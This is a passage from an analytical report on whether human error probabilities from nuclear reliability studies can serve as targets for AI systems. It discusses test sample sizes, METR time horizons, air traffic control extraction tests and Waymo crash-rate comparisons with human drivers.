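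For the hardest events, many predictions were too low. Most analysts expected trouble with the stuck gauges and gave HEPs above 0.1, but many of these estimates were still below the range the crews' results supported. The exception was the second deadline for cooling the reactor directly. Many analysts thought a crew that had missed the first deadline would probably miss the second too, but these crews usually met it.

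The study provided little information about easy events. When no crew failed, the range for the true HEP covered about three orders of magnitude, and the results ruled out only values above roughly 0.1. An HEP of 0.001 and one of 0.05 would both fit that result. The study also defined success more strictly than risk assessments often do, so its failure counts are not direct estimates of the HEPs in those assessments.

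A later American study used only four crews but had nine teams of analysts, with two or three teams for each method. For most events, the teams' HEPs were within a factor of about 10 to 30 of one another. Again, most methods underestimated the hardest event. The teams disagreed most about the easiest event, an uncomplicated burst tube. All nine correctly ranked it as the easiest, but their HEPs for it differed by a factor of about 1,000. HRA was clearly more reliable for ranking tasks by difficulty than for estimating how often people would fail at them.

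### The same method in different hands

Because several teams used each method, the researchers could separate the analyst's influence from the method's, as the NRC points out in its report on the American study. Some differences had simple causes. For the uncomplicated burst tube, two of the three teams using one method gave the crew no credit for noticing and correcting its own mistakes, so their HEPs were higher than the third team's. One low estimate for a different event came from a team that had misunderstood which failure to analyse.

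An earlier European exercise, run from the research centre at Ispra in Italy, tried to remove such differences one at a time. Boring and colleagues' 2008 review describes how fifteen teams from industry, regulators and research institutes analysed routine tests at a German reactor. At first, the teams divided the work into such different steps that nobody could compare their answers. The organisers then told every team which failures to analyse, but the estimates still varied widely. Finally, they specified a single failure in detail, so the teams only had to estimate its probability. The estimates varied less, but still differed considerably. Teams using THERP sometimes used different tables, and often chose different rows in the same table.

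THERP was nevertheless the most consistent method in the exercise. THERP and SLIM also agreed well with each other, partly because some teams had used THERP values to calibrate SLIM. The exercise had no observed error rates, so nobody could tell which team was right.

The NRC's *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* (2006) still lists inconsistency between practitioners among the frequent criticisms of HRA. In *Aggregation of Autocalculated Human Error Probabilities from Tasks to Human Failure Events* (2018), Boring, Rasmussen and colleagues suggest that vague task definitions may remain a significant cause of this inconsistency. They suggest checking computer-generated HEPs against observed data because human analysts vary too much to be a good benchmark. The same objection applies to using an analyst's HEP as a benchmark for AI. A developer who dislikes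 one target could commission a second analysis and may well get an easier target, even if everyone acts in good faith.

### Which way the figures err

The examinations and the simulator studies seem to show errors in opposite directions. The larger estimates were too high in the examinations, but the estimates for the hardest events were too low at Halden. Different conditions explain part of this, since the examinations tested individuals on set tasks, while the Halden crews faced unusually difficult simulated accidents.

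Another part may be statistical. Gore and colleagues grouped tasks by the size of the estimate. If estimates contain random error, many in the high group will be too high, and so will the group's average. The Halden researchers ranked events mainly by how the crews performed. For the events on which crews did worst, random error will make many estimates too low, because there is more room below the true value than above it. Random error would therefore produce both results even if the method had no overall bias.

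No single correction can therefore fix a parity target. An inaccurate HEP can cause a test to pass machines that are worse than the operators, or to reject machines that are better. If an analyst predicts that one in five crews will fail a task, but most of them actually fail, a machine that fails one time in three misses the target even though it does much better than the crews.

### Newer data

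The NRC has since tried to base its methods more firmly on data. In the draft report *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2021) concede that many conventional HRA methods lacked a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainties were at times large enough to affect the reliability of the agency's decisions. To address this, they collect error rates from many fields and sort them into 27 tables. Most of the tables cover a single influence on performance, such as noise, fatigue or interruptions. One gives the lowest HEPs, for people working in the best conditions, and others cover recovery and dependence.

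The tables draw on plant operations, simulators, other industries and laboratory experiments, but they also include expert judgment. Their main purpose is to supply numbers for the NRC's newer IDHEAS-ECA method, and they do not check the THERP tables row by row. A plant that wants a better-sourced target should therefore take it from the newer method instead of assuming that the new data confirm the old THERP value.

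The NRC's SACADA and South Korea's HuREX databases help with the missing denominator by recording operators' performance in simulators, where an observer can count successes as well as failures. But estimating an HEP of 0.001 to within roughly a factor of two either way requires about eight failures, and so about 8,000 opportunities for that particular error. The 4,071 examination tasks would not have been enough even if they had all been the same task. Simulator records can improve the figures much more quickly for difficult actions, at which people fail one time in ten or twenty.

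### How many trials an AI system needs

An AI system has an advantage as a test subject. A developer can run it through a simulated task thousands of times, which no crew would tolerate. Suppose that it completes *n* independent trials without an error. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

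$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean trials, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.001. Fourteen clean trials, the number of crews at Halden, would give an upper bound of 0.19. (The exact formula is better than 3/*n* for so few trials.)

The result of a test against a human error probability (HEP) depends heavily on how uncertain that HEP is. For example, an HEP with a median of 0.001 and an error factor of 5 ranges from 0.0002 to 0.005.

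| Human error rate used as the target | Trials needed with no errors | Trials needed if the system errs once |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 600 | 950 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 0.0002 | 15,000 | 24,000 |

A developer who chooses the top of the range needs 600 clean trials, and one who chooses the bottom needs 15,000. The smaller test costs less, but a system that passes it might have an error rate close to 0.005. If the operators at that plant actually err at a rate of 0.0002, the system could make almost 25 times as many errors as they do.

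A target set at the median has an even chance of being too lenient, because the true human rate may lie below it. A plant that wants to be 95% confident that a machine is no worse than its own operators has to set the target at the lower end of the range, 0.0002. If the uncertainty is as wide as Kirwan's results suggest, a factor of 33 instead of 5, the target falls to about 0.00003 and the test needs 100,000 trials without an error.

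A test that allows no errors will also often fail a good system. A system with a true error rate of 0.0005, half the target of 0.001, has a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error. To have an 80% chance, it would need an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. A longer test that allows some errors is fairer. With about 19,400 trials and a limit of 12 errors, a system with an error rate of 0.001 would pass 5% of the time, while one with a rate of 0.0005 would pass about 82% of the time.

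All these numbers hold only if the trials are independent and resemble the situations the system will face at the plant. If a program always gives the same output for the same input, running one scenario 3,000 times provides no more information than running it once. The developer needs 3,000 different scenarios, with realistic variation in gauges, faults and timing, and someone has to judge whether the system handled each one correctly.

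### Comparing people and machines directly

A developer could avoid the doubtful HEP by testing people and the AI system on the same task. For small error rates, this takes a very large trial. Let $p_1$ be the human error rate and $p_2$ the system's. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of trials on each side is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

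If people err at a rate of 0.001 and the system halves that rate, *n* is about 47,000. Over that many trials, people would make about 47 errors and the system 23 or 24. A hundred plants that each did the task once a month would need 39 years to supply the human half of the data. In a 2008 review, Boring and colleagues doubted that 1,000 simulator trials could validate a prediction of one error in a thousand, and said it would be impractical to run crews through that many. Their doubt is justified, because even if the prediction is exactly right, there is a 37% chance of no errors in 1,000 trials and a 26% chance of two or more.

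Using a published HEP saves the developer from running the human half of the trial. The 19,400-trial test does this by treating the human rate as a fixed 0.001. But running more trials of the AI system doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the human rate. Suppose the HEP is too high by a factor of two, like the average ASEP estimate, so that the operators really err at 0.0005. A system that also errs at 0.0005 will probably pass, and the developer will announce that it halves the human error rate, even though it is only as reliable as the operators.

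Direct comparison becomes practical when people fail more often.

| Human error rate | AI error rate | Trials needed on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 47,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 4,700 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 430 |

Even 430 crew runs would be about thirty times as many as Halden's 14 crews could provide if each did a task once. Several training centres could collect that many over a few years, however, if they agreed on the scenarios and on what counts as a failure. The tasks would be difficult ones, such as diagnosing a fault from misleading gauges. The simulator studies found the predicted HEPs least trustworthy for these tasks, so a plant would gain most from measuring its own operators on them before setting a target for a machine.

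## Whether the person and the AI system are doing the same task

Even an accurate HEP describes particular people doing a particular job with particular equipment. The second premise of the replacement argument is that the AI system will do the same job. But jobs with the same name can differ. For example, "restore the valve" may mean turning one handwheel or doing everything from reading the work order to signing it off.

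### Errors and failure events

Risk analysts define a human failure event as one in which a component, system or function fails or becomes unavailable because someone did the wrong thing or did nothing. *Task Decomposition in Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring and Joe, 2014) distinguishes this from a human error, which someone may correct in time or which may not affect the plant. A technician who turns the wrong handwheel, notices and turns it back has made an error but not caused a failure event. A developer therefore judges an AI system too harshly by counting all its wrong moves and comparing the total with a human error probability (HEP) for a failure event, and too leniently by comparing only its bad outcomes with an HEP for a single action.

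Analysts can identify failure events from the top down, by starting with equipment whose failure matters and asking how people could cause it, or from the bottom up, by studying the job and asking which possible errors matter. Boring and Joe report that nuclear analysts mostly work from the top down and that the two approaches don't always produce the same list. The top-down approach is good at finding skipped steps, because the procedure lists the steps. It is weaker at finding extra actions that no procedure mentions and latent errors, which have no effect until something else goes wrong. In a review of significant events at American nuclear plants that Boring and Joe cite, analysts found 270 human errors, with several in every event. Latent errors were about four times as common as errors with immediate effects.

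Boring and Joe's main example is the Deepwater Horizon, the drilling rig whose well blew out in 2010. A month earlier, the crew had damaged a rubber seal in the blowout preventer, the device meant to close off the well. Managers and operators also knew that one of its two control pods was not fully working. Drilling was about five weeks behind schedule and continued anyway. Managers also chose to hold back the well's pressure with seawater instead of drilling mud, over the chief driller's objection. Boring and Joe doubt that a top-down analysis would have identified these decisions. An AI system that plans maintenance or schedules work would make many similar decisions. If nobody has estimated how often people get such a decision wrong, there is no human error probability to use as the system's target.

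### Cutting the job into steps

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each with error probability *p*. If any error spoils the task and nobody corrects it, the task succeeds only when every step does, so

$$P(\text{task fails}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

With one error in a thousand per step, the failure probability grows quickly.

| Steps | Probability that the task fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
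| 693 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

To fail a 100-step task only once in a thousand attempts, a person or a machine would need an error rate of about 1 in 100,000 per step.

Boring and colleagues ran into this problem in their 2018 work on computer-generated HEPs. They simulated operators responding to a nuclear plant's loss of electrical power and calculated an HEP for each step of the procedures. The two failure events were failing to prepare the plant for shutdown after the grid went down and failing to start backup power after the diesel generators stopped. Each covered about 25 steps, with an average HEP per step of 0.0028 for the first event and 0.0041 for the second. The compounding formula would give failure probabilities of 6.7% and 9.7%. Boring and colleagues instead propose using the average or median step HEP for the whole event, which gives results about 24 times lower.

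Neither answer is convincing. The formula assumes that every slip makes the whole response fail, but Boring and colleagues point out that only some errors have consequences. Averaging would be right if about one slip in 25 made the whole response fail. That could be true of some procedures, but an analyst would have to show it for each one. Boring and colleagues call their work a first attempt.

Splitting a task more finely can also lower the HEP, as it did in the Ispra exercise. Boring and Joe explain that the finer analyses took too little account of dependence, which made their HEPs unrealistically low. Kelly and Boring's two-valve example accounts for dependence and gives an HEP of 0.005. Treating the two misses as independent would give 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, which is one-fiftieth of that.

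Under the THERP method's sensible rule for where a task ends, the analyst keeps adding steps until the next one no longer depends on those before it. Boring and Joe say analysts now widely misapply this part of the method, using dependence to link separate failure events instead of the steps within a single event. They suggest grouping steps only if they belong together logically, involve the same people and equipment, and can be grouped without hiding a dependence the analyst needs to see.

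An AI system may also take different steps from a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a guide from a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, notes that AI agents usually take fewer actions than people on tasks they complete, often writing code in one go that a person would write in several attempts. An error rate per step would then use different units for the person and the AI system. Comparing how often each causes the same failure event avoids this problem.

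### What a 27-hour time horizon implies

METR measures AI agents by their time horizon. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. That is 1,620 minutes of a skilled person's work. If the agent were equally likely to fail in every one of those minutes, its failure rate *h* per minute would satisfy

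$$(1-h)^{1620} = 0.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad h \approx \frac{\ln 2}{1620} \approx 0.0004$$

This is less than half of one in a thousand, and yet the agent fails half of its tasks.

An HEP is a probability of error per opportunity, so this per-minute figure is not an HEP. If software work offers one opportunity for error every ten minutes, the agent's error probability is 0.0043 per opportunity, about four times the familiar human figure. If it offers one every ten seconds, the probability is 0.00007, about a fourteenth of that figure. A developer could therefore make the agent look worse or better than a plant operator by choosing how finely to divide the work.

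The constant-rate assumption also gives the task lengths at which the agent would reach higher levels of reliability.

| Chance of success | Length of task for a skilled person |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | 8.7 hours |
| 99% | 23 minutes |
| 99.9% | 2.3 minutes |

By this estimate, an agent with a 27-hour horizon would match a one-in-a-thousand HEP only on tasks that take two or three minutes. Nobody has checked the estimates in the bottom rows. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

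There is good evidence that the failure rate is not constant. METR reports that GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If failures occurred at random at a constant rate, the agent would get the same result in all six runs on at most about 7% of these tasks, but it did so on about two thirds. Whether GPT-5 succeeded therefore depended mostly on the task rather than on chance.

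Difficulty for AI also rises less regularly with task length than a constant failure rate per minute would imply. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Under a constant rate, an agent that failed 5% of the 2-minute tasks would fail 54% of the 30-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. A mistake also need not end a task. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attribute longer horizons partly to models getting better at adapting to their mistakes.

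The per-minute figure is useful for showing how a low rate adds up over a long task, but not for predicting how an agent will do on a particular job. For a plant, the pattern METR found is in some ways better than a constant rate, because if an agent nearly always succeeds at one kind of job and nearly always fails at another, testers can find out which is which in a few runs. They would need to report the two kinds separately, since an average over both would be misleading for each.

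The 27-hour horizon is also uncertain because it depends on how long people took to do the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. For a 27-hour horizon, this gives a failure rate between about 0.0002 and 0.001 per minute. Long tasks are particularly hard to time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, although METR has since added longer tasks.

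A time horizon also doesn't measure how often people fail at the same tasks. METR calculates human time from successful attempts only; when ErnestScribbler took failed attempts into account, the horizons rose by 28% to 47%. An AI system that fails half of all 27-hour tasks might therefore do much worse than the skilled people METR hires, or not very differently from them. METR likens these people to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, whereas an HEP for a control room usually applies to staff who know their own plant well, so the two groups are not quite comparable.

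### Tidy tasks and untidy jobs

METR chooses self-contained, clearly specified tasks so that a computer can score them. It warns that most jobs are messier and that agents do worse on messier tasks. Agents also score substantially lower when someone judges their work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

The strongest models still show this gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual work from the research group Epoch AI. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful.

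*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with those OpenAI and Google report from their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the difference may come from the extrapolation or from differences in what the companies count as a task. But even a much smaller ratio would matter to a plant that tests an AI system on neat exercises before letting it run maintenance.

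The THERP tables give a human error probability of 0.003 for omitting a step when using a checklist. That task is well defined, because the checklist already lists the steps. The comparison is fair if the AI system will have the same checklist, but the figure is irrelevant if the system will have to write the checklist itself.

### Errors that do unequal harm

An HEP measures how often a given type of error occurs, regardless of the harm it does. A PRA accounts for consequences separately, by modeling what each failure event leads to. A parity target uses the HEP without that model, so it leaves out the consequences.

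Suppose a person and an AI system both record air traffic controllers' instructions, and each gets 10 in 10,000 wrong (the numbers are invented). Nine of the person's errors are wrong radio frequencies and one is a wrong altitude, while the AI system makes five errors of each kind. The AI system meets the parity target but records five times as many wrong altitudes as the person.

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham et al., 2026) tested how far ordinary accuracy scores hide such differences. The researchers gave language models 500 transcribed utterances from American and European air traffic control and asked them to extract each instruction and its details. Forty controllers in China, Singapore and India rated how serious it would be to miss each kind of detail. From these ratings, the researchers gave callsigns, runways and altitudes a weight of 1, radio frequencies 0.4, and the name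 of the control unit 0.2.

Even a weighted average can hide a dangerous mistake. If a model reads "descend flight level 240" as 250, it puts the aircraft 1,000 feet too high, but it still scores 0.68 because the other details are right. Chang and colleagues therefore prefer a score that multiplies instead of adding. If the missed details carry a share *s* of the total weight, the score is approximately

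$$\left(10^{-5}\right)^{s}$$

Altitude carries about a third of the weight, so getting it wrong reduces the multiplied score to 0.02. Naming the wrong control unit gives a multiplied score of 0.39, compared with a weighted average of 0.92. When controllers rated 200 outputs for acceptability, their ratings correlated at 0.68 with the multiplied score, 0.59 with the weighted average and 0.44 with a standard accuracy score.

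The multiplied score still doesn't measure harm, because the weights express controllers' views of relative importance, not the probability of a collision. Chang and colleagues included the constant $10^{-5}$ only to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, and they report that changing it leaves their scores and rankings the same. That may be true of the rankings, but it can't be true of every score, since with $10^{-4}$ the wrong control unit would score about 0.47 instead of 0.39.

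A second test shows more directly that models with similar error counts can differ greatly in how reliable their warnings would be to a controller. Pilots repeat instructions back to the controller so that the controller can catch misunderstandings. Chang and colleagues wrote 1,000 such readbacks, 700 of them with a planted error, and asked models whether each was correct and how dangerous any error was. GPT-4o mini judged correctness accurately 79% of the time and Qwen-Plus 78%. A model that called every readback wrong would have scored 70%. But GPT-4o mini rated the danger too low in 46% of the readbacks, and Qwen-Plus in only 5%.

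The models tested date from spring 2026 or earlier, and later ones may do much better. The readbacks also contain far more errors than real radio traffic, so the results do not estimate how often a model would fail in service. Better models would not remove the difficulty with counting. A plant can avoid it by setting a separate target for each serious failure event, but serious errors should be rarer, so the tests take longer. Testing a limit of 1 wrong altitude in 10,000, for instance, takes about 30,000 trials without a wrong altitude.

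### Equal averages with different weak spots

People's error rates rise with fatigue and stress, and Boring and Joe note that stress lingers after its cause has gone. Testing a person on each step separately would miss this lingering effect. In the simulated power loss, the human error probabilities were higher in the second phase because the crew had less time and the situation had become more complex.

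An AI system does not get tired at the end of a night shift, but it may do badly with an input unlike those in its training, such as a gauge stuck at a plausible value or a work order in unfamiliar wording. Its performance also depends heavily on its instructions. When Chang and colleagues added air traffic control rules and worked examples to the prompt, the share of aircraft headings that four models extracted exactly rose from 21% to 77% on average. Many of the earlier misses were mild, because the model had found the number but put it in the wrong part of its answer. Even so, an error rate for an AI system applies to a model with a particular prompt, just as an HEP applies to an operator with a particular procedure.

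The invented figures below describe a person and a machine that both err once in a thousand jobs on average.

| Conditions | Share of jobs | Person's error rate | Machine's error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rested staff, familiar equipment state | 90% | 0.0005 | 0.0001 |
| End of a long shift, familiar state | 5% | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Unfamiliar equipment state | 5% | 0.001 | 0.018 |
| All jobs | 100% | 0.001 | 0.001 |

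The machine is much better on 95% of the jobs and 18 times worse on the rest. In an accident, far more than 5% of the jobs would involve unfamiliar equipment states, so the machine would be least reliable when reliability mattered most. If the machine did the familiar jobs and people did the unfamiliar ones, the overall error rate would fall to 0.00015, less than a sixth of the rate for either alone. This only works if someone can tell in advance which jobs are unfamiliar, but a stuck gauge may give no sign that anything is unusual.

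### What a matched comparison has to hold fixed

A fair comparison starts with a definition of the failure event. For the emergency water valve, this might be "the valve is not fully open when the maintenance crew hands the system back". The person and the AI system then need the same starting point, the same time limit and the same chances to correct themselves before a failure is counted. They also need the same mix of jobs, with enough difficult ones to estimate a separate error rate for each set of conditions that matters.

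Boring and Joe describe useful tests, from the NRC's simulator database SACADA and its predecessor HERA, for whether a stretch of work is really several tasks. An analyst asks whether different people take part, and whether an action has a different goal, involves different equipment or has different consequences from the rest. For AI, METR similarly counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. By the same reasoning, a year of monthly valve restorations is twelve opportunities for error.

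The person and the AI system do not need the same interface. A person reads the valve's position from a dial, and an AI system may get it from a data feed, which removes the risk of misreading the dial but adds the risk of acting on old data. Making the system read the dial through a camera would make the two tasks more alike, but the test would be less relevant to how the system would be used. It is better to let each use the equipment it would have on the job, and to count a data feed failure against the AI system if the failure leaves the valve shut.

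Undocumented work is the hardest part of a task to match. Boring and colleagues observe that analysts often model physical actions, such as opening a valve, more fully than monitoring and decision-making. A technician who walks to the valve may also notice a puddle under the next pump and report it. The HEP for restoring the valve does not include this, and a motor that opens the valve remotely cannot do it. Before comparing error rates, plant staff therefore have to find out what else the technician does on the way and decide who will do it once the valve is opened remotely.

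## What direct comparisons of people and AI systems have found

The third premise of the replacement argument is that the AI system's measured error rate is no higher than the human figure. Driving provides unusually good evidence for testing this premise. People drive so much that their crash rates are based on hundreds of thousands of police reports, whereas the largest count of nuclear operators' errors described earlier included only 45. Since 2021, the American road safety regulator, NHTSA, has also required companies to report crashes involving automated cars. One company, Waymo, publishes how many miles its taxis drive with nobody at the wheel, so its crashes per mile can be calculated.

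### Waymo's crash rates

In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that American car insurers fund. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in those years, and people drove about 222 billion in the same urban areas. Both totals exclude freeways, where the driverless cars did not yet operate.

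Waymo's own comparison had covered 271.3 million miles in five areas by June 2026. It uses the methods of a peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles and sorted crashes into eleven types.

| Source and type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | People, per million miles | Ratio (95% interval) |
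|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, crashes worth reporting to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Teoh and colleagues, nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Waymo, any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 0.18 (0.15–0.21) |
| Waymo, airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 0.18 (0.15–0.23) |
| Waymo, serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.05 (0.01–0.15) |

The intervals in the last three rows are based on the number of Waymo crashes (about 183, 80 and 3) and leave out any uncertainty in the human rates. Waymo's cars crash far less often than the average driver on the city streets where the cars operate, and the third premise holds there by a wide margin.

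The serious-injury figure is the least certain. Waymo's cars had about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo takes severity from police reports and classes a crash as unknown if it can't get the report in time, so the count of 3 may be a little low. Waymo also doesn't adjust the human figure for serious crashes that were never reported to the police, which biases the comparison in the other direction.

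Waymo's advantage over human drivers is much larger for some types of crash than for others. Waymo estimates that people driving the same distance would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, while its cars had 15. For crashes in which one vehicle runs into the back of another, the numbers are 169 and 88. A car has much more control over its distance from the vehicle ahead than over the driver behind, and Teoh and colleagues report these two kinds of rear-end crash separately. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead at 0.09 times the human rate (0.02 to 0.37), although this estimate rests on just two crashes. Other vehicles ran into the back of Waymo's cars at 0.60 times the human rate (0.35 to 1.03), so the true rate could be as high as it is for people.

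### Deciding what counts as a crash

Waymo has to report scrapes that few drivers would mention to the police. To make its record comparable with that of human drivers, Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and company branding. At least two of the three reviewers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents on public roads, and the result of the comparison depends heavily on which of them are counted.

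| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Against the human rate of 4.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| Reportable only | 25 | 0.5 | 88% lower |

The first row is unfair to Waymo because human drivers also have minor collisions that never reach a police database. Of the other two rows, Teoh and colleagues used the middle one, which is more cautious. Their judgments about which incidents were reportable look sensible, since the police were involved in 68% of those incidents and 16% of the rest. Still, a different threshold for what counts as reportable could change the conclusion.

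The human rate also depends on definitions. Teoh and colleagues put people's injury crashes at 1.49 per million miles, while Waymo puts them at 3.77. Waymo raises the police-reported figure by nearly half because, according to NHTSA, about 32% of injury crashes go unreported. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 1.27 and Waymo gives 6.71, probably because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including quieter places.

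The two studies report different crash rates but almost the same ratio between AI and human drivers, because each tries to count crashes the same way for both. Comparing a rate from one study with a rate from the other would be a serious mistake. Waymo's AI rate (0.67) and the other study's human rate (1.49) give a reduction of 55%, while the other study's AI rate (0.28) and Waymo's human rate (3.77) give 93%. A developer who compares an AI system's test results with an HEP from a handbook runs the same risk. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes matters less, since without it the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

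Waymo also warns against confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. Per million miles driven, that is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles. A taxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9, a fleet as safe as human drivers would appear to crash about three-quarters more often.

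A tow can indicate less damage to an automated car than to a human-driven one, because companies tow an automated car that cannot resume driving itself, however light the damage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied crash reports from all the companies that run automated cars in the United States. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159, even though the automated car was usually the one standing still. If any tow makes a crash serious, backing crashes form ten times as large a share of serious crashes for automated cars as for human drivers, but if only a tow of the other vehicle counts, automated cars have no serious backing crashes.

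### Empty cars and other drivers' mistakes

A driverless taxi on its way to collect a passenger has no occupants who could be injured. Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 31 involved an empty car. Six of those 31 crashes had a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 crashes with people on board.

A rough correction assumes that crashes of empty cars would have injured people as often as crashes of occupied ones did. The 21 crashes with a known or possible injury would then become 29. Human drivers would have had about 85 over the same distance, so the reduction shrinks from 75% to 66%. Jang instead measured how often someone was hurt once a crash had occurred. This happened in 28% of the automated cars' more serious crashes, in 44% of those with passengers in the automated car, and in 66% of the human drivers' crashes. By this measure, empty cars explain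 about 42% of the difference in severity.

Waymo points out that its airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes in which an airbag opened fell by as much as crashes with an injury. Empty cars therefore cannot account for most of the reduction, though they make the injury figures look somewhat better.

Crash counts also include crashes that the automated car did nothing to cause, which makes them a poor match for an error probability. Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor in only 10 of the 64 crashes, or 0.2 per million miles. Their human data have no such judgment. But if every human crash has exactly one main contributor, their counts of one-vehicle, two-vehicle and larger crashes imply about

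$$0.54 + \frac{2.82}{2} + \frac{0.63}{3} \approx 2.2$$

per million miles. Waymo's cars would then cause crashes at about a tenth of the human rate, a bigger advantage than the headline figure suggests.

That estimate relies on descriptions written by the companies. Jang had a language model read similar descriptions and determine which vehicle hit which, using only the points of contact. In 26 crashes, the coded data showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, but the model identified it as such in only 7. Jang attributes this to the model drifting toward the company's framing of events. People may resist that framing better, but it could still affect their judgments because they read the same accounts.

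Jang's own estimate therefore uses the coded data. In rear-end crashes between human drivers, there is one striking vehicle for every struck one. Automated cars struck another vehicle only 0.12 times for each time they were struck (0.05 to 0.23). Without Waymo, which dominates the data, the ratio is 0.14 (0 to 0.45). A car that often brakes for no visible reason could also have a low ratio, because other drivers would hit it from behind more often. This is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Teoh and colleagues' rates per mile suggest that other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind no more often than they hit each other.

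### Which drivers the benchmark covers

The human crash rate includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that it measures how people actually drive, not how well they could drive. In this respect, the crash rate is an easier standard for an AI system to beat than a nominal HEP from the THERP handbook, which describes qualified and experienced staff in decent working conditions.

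To match Waymo's overall rate, sober and attentive drivers would have to crash 68% less often per mile than drivers as a whole. This is difficult to check because the police record which drivers in crashes had been drinking, but there is no good count of the miles people drive sober. For its own safety decisions, Waymo uses simulated conflicts to compare its cars with a model of an unimpaired driver who is looking at the hazard, but it cannot turn that model into a crash rate.

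Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers in general and 90% lower than for people driving recent models, so the age of the cars explains very little of the difference.

Human crash rates vary widely by location. By Waymo's figures, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's cars have 0.56 and 0.67. The reduction is 71% in Phoenix and 90% in San Francisco mainly because the human rates differ, which could reflect the drivers or the streets. A fleet could meet the San Francisco benchmark with more than three times the injury crash rate of human drivers in Phoenix.

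Waymo's low crash rate was also measured with cars that can ask a remote employee for advice in unusual situations. The figures don't show how the cars would perform without that help.

### Why fatal crashes take so much longer

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles. Human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving 50 million miles would have 1.1 fatal crashes on average and a 33% chance of having none. Waymo's record is therefore encouraging, but it is very weak evidence that its vehicles have fewer fatal crashes per mile than human drivers.

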